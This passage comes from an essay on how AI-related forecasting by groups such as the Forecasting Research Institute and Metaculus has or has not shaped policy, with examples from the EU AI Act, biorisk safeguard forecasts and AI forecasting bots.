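The published call supports part of this. Open Philanthropy argued that existing benchmarks couldn't settle the debate about what AI agents would soon be able to do, and used the tournament as evidence. Experts who were worried about AI and experts who were skeptical had made the same forecasts about benchmark scores, so better scores were unlikely to resolve their disagreement. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, also commented on a draft of the call.

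It is harder to show that the tournament changed their choice. Their call also cited many other critics of existing benchmarks, and they had talked informally with AI researchers who expected powerful agents within years, so they might have launched the program without the tournament. Rosenberg also hasn't shown that the $25 million in grants led to better decisions about AI.

The pattern of agreement and disagreement was the finding that mattered here, and it would have been useful even if the forecasts were wrong. The tournament's forecasters did underestimate progress on benchmarks, which if anything strengthened the case for harder tests.

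Two forecasting organizations received money from the program. Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 for FRI to help build a test of AI systems' forecasting ability and $532,400 for Metaculus to run tournaments between AI systems and people. Together these grants come to about 2.5% of the total. The call also excluded expert surveys and tournaments like FRI's own, so it doesn't look like a way of funding more forecasting. Open Philanthropy already supported the field, though, and is easier to persuade than a government department.

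Rosenberg's claims about AI companies are larger and much harder to check. Several companies have scaling policies, which commit them to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Rosenberg says that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has informed decisions about these policies, and believes that its work on biological risk and other dangers has affected important choices. FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* estimates how far particular safeguards would reduce the risk of an epidemic. But Rosenberg names no company or decision and says that FRI can't share many of the details, so outsiders have only FRI's word that the forecasts changed anything.

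Rosenberg also says that FRI has advised senior US national security decision-makers, and that some took an interest when its research suggested that AI systems could match the best human forecasters within about a year. Interest in a new forecasting tool is weaker evidence than a decision that relied on a forecast. FRI has also given presentations to government bodies including the Congressional Budget Office, which analyzes budgets for the US Congress, and the UK's technology department, so it has access to officials who could use its work.

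Citations of FRI's work are easy to confirm. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) drew on new FRI research for forecasts, as they acknowledge in the foreword to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review for policymakers published by the UK government. But they were advising governments and had no power to make decisions themselves. In their chapter on AI capabilities by 2030, they found little expert consensus on whether progress would level off or accelerate. An official could reasonably respond by preparing for both, but that choice would be difficult to trace to any one forecast.

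Rosenberg also mentions citations in RAND reports. One of these reports, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cites FRI's expert panel but groups it with surveys prone to bias. Simply counting citations would give this one the same weight as a recommendation to use the panel's results.

The public evidence described so far doesn't link Metaculus or Good Judgment to a named AI policy decision. News outlets have cited Metaculus, and outsiders can't see how Good Judgment's clients use the forecasts they buy.

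### A forecasting requirement in European rules

The European Union has made forecasting part of its regulation of the most advanced AI models. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. Companies that sign the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, agree to write a safety framework that divides each serious risk into tiers and describes the safeguards needed at each tier. The framework must also include "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier their existing models have reached.

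The estimates can be date ranges or probability distributions. Companies can use surveys and forecasts made jointly with other developers, and they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. A company that expects to reach a higher tier in six months could use its forecast to start building the safeguards now, but the clause doesn't require it to. The same part of the code requires safeguards once a model reaches a tier, and a company could satisfy the forecasting clause even if its engineers never consulted the estimate.

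METR (2025) gave companies some help with the requirement by publishing a sample framework with a section for these timelines. CADE, a civil society project that follows digital policy, reports in *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* that the code's signatories discussed combining their estimates into an industry-wide forecast in March 2026. Its summary of the following meeting, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), doesn't mention the combined forecast. The code shows that regulators want companies to make forecasts, but it is not yet clear whether the forecasts affect what companies do.

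The experts who led the drafting of the chapter used a forecast more directly, to publicly recommend a policy change. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The drafters had written their rules for about 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass this threshold within a few years. They therefore urged the Commission to update the threshold or find another way to limit the rules to the most advanced models. Their statement was published with the code, so it doesn't show how the Commission responded.

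The drafters also warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of following the latest AI developments and working out what they meant for the office's work. They recommended a foresight unit to do this. The US intelligence agencies had a similar gap, with plenty of forecasts but no office responsible for using them.

### How to measure influence

Confidentiality plausibly explains some of the missing evidence. An AI company may not want to publish the weaknesses that led it to change a safeguard, and a security agency may not want to reveal which questions it asked. But confidentiality hides failures as well as successes. If an organization can publish only the cases its partners approve, readers can't tell how many other partners ignored its forecasts.

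FRI has shown case studies to its funders and asked them to judge the value of its work. This is better than no outside check, but Coefficient Giving has also commissioned FRI's research for its own grantmaking, so it is judging work that it uses. In their study of the intelligence market, Samotin and colleagues promised interviewees anonymity and so learned how officials had treated a classified system. An independent researcher could interview AI company staff in the same way, including both those who rejected forecasts and those who used them.

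FRI also sets itself targets for prominent citations, which are at least public and countable. But an organization trying to increase its citations may choose questions that interest journalists and report writers, and these may not be the questions a regulator needs answered to draft a rule.

Even with full access, an evaluator would have to estimate what would have happened without the forecast. Officials usually receive a forecast alongside staff analysis, lobbying and news, and several of these may support the same decision. Similarly, a company that strengthens its safeguards after reading a forecast might have done so anyway if its own tests had also found a dangerous capability.

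Eva Vivalt, an economist involved in a platform that collects forecasts of social science results, has suggested a way to estimate how much forecasts influence spending. An evaluator would find what share of an organization's budget goes to programs that use forecasts, and then how much the forecasts change spending within those programs. Vivalt also suggests pooling confidential cases from several forecasting groups to roughly estimate the groups' combined effect.

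For example, suppose a foundation spends $1 billion a year and uses forecasts in programs that account for 5% of its budget, or $50 million. If the forecasts lead it to move 10% of that money to different projects, they have redirected $5 million. Moving the money doesn't show that the forecasts improved anything. If the new projects do 20% more good per dollar than the old ones, the gain is equivalent to $1 million of extra spending, but if they do less good, the forecasts have caused a loss.

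An organization can fairly easily find what share of its budget goes to programs that asked for forecasts, because it can list those programs. The effect of the forecasts within each program is harder to measure. Staff could write down how they plan to divide the money before they see a forecast, then compare that plan with how they divide it afterward. A foundation with many similar grants could also give its staff forecasts for a random half of the applications and compare their decisions on the two halves. Vivalt knew of no randomized trials of whether forecasts improve decisions, but was working on one.

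Vivalt could think of organizations and governments that had some interest in forecasts and together spent more than $100 billion a year, but expected the vast majority of interested organizations to do nothing substantial with the forecasts. Abramovitch distrusted any argument that multiplies a small percentage by a huge number, because people are bad at estimating small percentages. Vivalt replied that the percentage was a share of spending, which an organization could track, and that the 1% in the original example was only an illustration. Abramovitch's objection still applies if organizations guess the share instead of checking their budgets.

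This approach suits funders better than regulators, because regulators make few major decisions, and those have little to do with the size of their own budgets. A regulator could instead keep dated notes of what its officials planned to do before they saw a forecast, what would change their minds, and what they decided afterward. An outside evaluator could read the notes in confidence, including those on forecasts that confirmed the original plan.

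## Writing forecasting questions that bear on a decision

Officials who have written down what would change their minds have most of what they need to write a forecasting question. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), proposes that the people who will use a forecast help write the question, because the IARPA tournaments favored questions that were easy to settle.

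### Starting from the decision

One of the tournament questions Sempere criticized was about how much performance per dollar the best graphics chip would offer on various dates. Suppose the European Commission wants to decide in 2027 whether to raise the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. Cheaper chips would push more companies over the threshold, and the drafters of the code of practice had planned for only 5 to 15 companies. A question written for the Commission might be: "On 31 December 2028, will more than 30 companies offer a model in the EU that they trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations?"

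The Commission also has to decide what probability would make it act. It might judge that keeping the threshold and having too many companies to supervise would be three times as bad as raising it needlessly and letting some risky models escape the rules. If *p* is the probability of more than 30 companies, raising the threshold makes sense when 3 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 25%. A forecast of 60% would therefore favor raising it. A forecast of chip prices would be harder to act on, because an official would still have to guess how many companies would buy the chips and what they would train.

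However, the new question is harder to resolve. Anyone can look up a chip's price and test score, but AI companies often keep their training figures secret. Even a company willing to share them might not know what to report, because, as Sempere points out, people disagree about whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one calculation or two. That choice could put the same model above or below the threshold. The question could specify that Epoch AI's public estimates decide the answer, but forecasters would then be predicting what Epoch AI will publish, and it might stop publishing. The question also has to say "10²⁵" instead of "the threshold", or the Commission could change the answer by changing the rule.

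FAS proposes adding a simple way for officials to request forecasts, and later reviewing how the forecasts affected decisions. One organization it suggested to run the program, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, has since closed. The approach works only if officials can name a decision in advance.

### Forecasting the effect of a policy

An official choosing between policies needs to know how much each one would reduce the risk. A conditional policy forecast gives two probabilities of a harm, one if the government adopts a measure and one if it doesn't. Rosenberg says decision-makers often find these the most helpful forecasts FRI produces.

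FRI's largest published example concerns biological weapons and accidents. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. They asked for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then asked how that probability would change in 13 scenarios where large language models (LLMs) had gained some new capability, and how much safeguards would lower the risk again.

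| Scenario | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the safeguards would require developers to keep the most advanced models closed, so that outsiders couldn't download them, and to protect them against "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's refusals. Companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA would also have to screen their customers and orders.

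In the influenza scenario, the safeguards reduce the risk by 0.85 percentage points, which would prevent at least 850 deaths a year on average. A government that valued each death avoided at $10 million could justify spending up to $8.5 billion a year on the safeguards. If it thought the scenario was only 10% likely, the benefit would fall to $850 million a year. These figures are rough, partly because the difference between two medians may not equal the median expert's estimate of the difference. The 0.4% also assumes the whole package, so a legislature that could pass only the DNA screening law shouldn't expect the full reduction.

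A government could also use the forecasts to decide when to act, by preparing the safeguards in advance and imposing them once a model matched the virologists. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but FRI and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. A government that relied on the experts' dates would have been at least five years late, but it could have acted on time by watching for the event itself.

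The event may not have been as dangerous as the experts had expected. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. In the group with access to language models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group to succeed. When the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded in a repeat of the trial.

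Comparing the two surveys gives a rough check on the conditional forecast. Experts in the first survey put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had done so by the second survey, but the starting estimate there was still 0.3%, even though it covered a slightly wider range of outbreaks. The panels had different mixes of people, and some members of the second may not have heard about the virology result. People may also change their minds less than they say they will.

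A forecast about a policy that nobody adopts cannot be checked against what happened. If governments pass the screening law, forecasters will never learn what would have happened without it. Even the forecast that assumes the law passes is hard to score, because an epidemic will probably not happen that year whether the risk is 0.4% or 1.25%.

An accurate conditional probability can also mislead a policymaker. Suppose the coming year has a 20% chance of being dangerous, with a 4% risk of an epidemic, and an 80% chance of being calm, with a 0.5% risk. A screening law would halve the risk in either case. But legislators are more likely to act when they see danger, so they have an 80% chance of passing the law in a dangerous year and a 20% chance in a calm one. A perfect forecaster would then put the risk at 1.1% if the law passes and 0.7% if it doesn't. The law seems to raise the risk because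 its passage is a sign that the year is dangerous.

Question writers can help forecasters avoid this mistake by asking them to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the law passes. Williams and colleagues similarly told experts to take the AI capability as given, then asked how the measures would change the risk. Such wording makes the question clearer, but the answer is still an expert's untested opinion about cause and effect.

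### Early signs of a distant outcome

Some outcomes are too vague or too far away to forecast directly, so Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried forecasting measurable trends that would appear first. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) described three ways the world might look in 2025. In the first, tensions between the United States and China had risen while the AI industry boomed. In the second, tensions had risen but the industry had declined and come to depend on defense money. In the third, the industry boomed, relations were better, and the workforce was remote and global. Each would call for different policies on issues such as export controls and immigration.

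The researchers listed trends that would lead to each scenario and chose statistics to track them. For rising tensions, they used trade, visas for highly skilled Chinese citizens, American opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. Forecasters, mostly graduate students, saw past figures for each statistic and predicted future ones. Page and colleagues measured how far the crowd's forecast was from a simple extension of the past trend, and divided that by the width of the trend's 95% confidence interval. For example, the crowd expected trade in 2021 to be $142 billion below the trend, and the interval was $156 billion wide, which gave a score of 0.9. The four scores averaged 0.6, so the crowd expected tensions to grow faster than the past trends implied.

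The crowd also expected defense spending on AI to exceed its trend, which favored both scenarios with rising tensions over the third. But its forecasts gave only weak evidence about which of those two was more likely, because the score for commercial investment in AI was 0.2. That weak signal was right about the industry, which has grown a great deal since 2020, but a department choosing between two expensive policies would still have wanted stronger evidence. CSET later checked 16 questions that had resolved and found early signs that the crowd might be good at spotting departures from trends.

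This method could help officials who disagree about the future but agree about what to do if a particular scenario arrives. They could choose in advance which changes in the statistics would lead them to review their policy. However, the result depends on how much weight each statistic gets. If trade counts for half of the tension score and airspace incursions for a tenth, the average rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Page and colleagues didn't calculate scores for whole scenarios because they thought this would magnify errors without adding much insight. They also acknowledged that forecasters might skew their answers to promote a policy. Forecasters are probably most tempted to do this when they know which number would trigger a decision, as they would if the Commission published its 25% threshold.

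CSET's researchers chose indicators using their own judgement, while FRI has tried to measure which ones are most worth knowing. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that estimate. The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then around 20 minutes each on a shorter list. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

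McCaslin and colleagues used these answers to calculate how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction each question would be expected to remove. A question scores low if the event is almost impossible, however shocking it would be, or if the event is likely but would change nobody's mind. They also scored ten popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold this way.

| Question | Where it came from | Uncertainty removed |
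|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Will AI reach "human-machine intelligence parity"? | Platform | 0.14% |
| A question about language models playing chess | Platform | 0.00% |

Among questions that resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance. The comparison gives the interview questions an advantage, because platform users choose questions that interest them rather than trying to learn about extinction. Experts and superforecasters also valued different questions. The experts ranked the one about intelligence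 parity third of the 13 they rated, but the superforecasters thought it almost useless.

These scores measure how much people's beliefs would change, but a large change in belief may not affect any decision. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and said it would be about 13 times higher, or roughly 3%, if AI systems shut many people out of their money or basic rights. The experts' estimate would rise from 17% to about 32%. If a safety measure makes sense at any risk above 1%, the event would persuade the superforecasters to adopt it, but the experts would have adopted it already.

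With only eight superforecasters, one person could greatly affect the results, and the question about people being shut out scored high in large part because of one strong opinion. Many participants also found conditional forecasts confusing. For example, someone might put the risk of extinction at 1%, the chance of an event at 50%, and the risk of extinction if that event occurs at 10%. The last two answers imply an overall risk of at least 5%, which contradicts the first. The survey software asked people to correct such contradictions, but it couldn't show whether their corrected answers were accurate. Some of the questions will resolve in 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the forecasters then whether they have changed their minds as much as they predicted. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series based on the study, runs until 2100.

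### Giving reasons along with the number

Even when a question is well chosen, an official may not know the reasoning behind the forecast. Sempere has found it more meaningful for forecasters to study a topic in depth and write a report that includes predictions. Platforms discourage this because their scoring rewards people for answering many questions and most forecasters earn little or nothing. In the AI Act example, forecasters could explain in a report which assumptions about chip supply led them to expect more than 30 companies. The Commission could then revise the estimate itself if supply fell short.

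Busy officials may not read a long report, but a short one for someone who has asked a specific question has a better chance.

The Swift Centre's director thinks that exposing a 40-point gap between colleagues' estimates is worth more than a small gain in accuracy. The agency in the earlier example should impose a safeguard if the probability of harm is above 8%. If one official says 5% and another says 45%, the average is 25% and the agency acts. But the first official may have seen a test result that the second hasn't, and they would find this out only by discussing why they disagree. Small gains in accuracy matter more when estimates are close to the threshold. If the officials say 7% and 10%, a difference of two or three points can change whether the agency acts.

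Discussion can also produce agreement for bad reasons. In the second round of the survey by Parry and colleagues, estimates of outbreak risk fell within a much narrower range than in the first. By then the forecasters had seen the trial results and each other's forecasts, so they may have learned from the evidence or moved toward the group.

Stebbins and colleagues propose adding forecasts to intelligence analysts' existing techniques. For example, a "red team", which argues an adversary's case, might give a probability for each step in its argument. Analysts may find these forecasts less threatening than the classified prediction market because they would not replace established methods. FAS similarly recommends including forecasts in regular intelligence briefings. But unless someone has to respond when a forecast contradicts the written assessment, analysts could include the number and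 carry on as before.

### Letting officials ask AI forecasters

All of these methods take people a lot of time. AI forecasters are much cheaper, and on short-term questions they are now about as accurate as professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so an agency would have to choose its bots carefully.

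In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disagreed in *Not So Fast*. It said AI had not matched its superforecasters in client work, though its sample was small. It also cited the large lead of Metaculus' professionals, which had almost disappeared by spring 2026. Its stronger objection is that Metaculus asks the bots short-term questions, so their scores reveal little about how well they would forecast a rare epidemic or a law's effects over ten years.

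Within those limits, an official could ask a bot how many companies will pass 10²⁵ calculations, repeat the question for 10²⁶, and read the reasoning behind each answer the same day. Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper, and says decision-makers particularly want to use confidential documents. A regulator can't post a company's unpublished safety tests on a public platform, but it could give them to a model running on its own secure computers. The regulator would need to watch for conflicts of interest, since it might also regulate the model's developer. Comparing models from several developers would help.

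In the interviews about the intelligence market, interviewees raised bureaucratic politics more often than any other barrier, and cost and convenience were not the main ones. Bots would do little about bureaucratic politics, because an analyst who gains nothing by citing a human forecast also gains nothing by citing a bot's. They could do more about doubts over accuracy, because an agency could test them on hundreds of its own short-term questions and have the scores within months.

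Policymakers who can't see what to do with a probability won't benefit from getting one more easily unless someone first connects it to a choice they face. People building AI forecasting tools, some of them in government, have told the Swift Centre's director that users mostly want help finding the right questions. McCaslin and colleagues think language models could help write and filter questions for conditional trees. Officials would still have to say what they would do with each answer.
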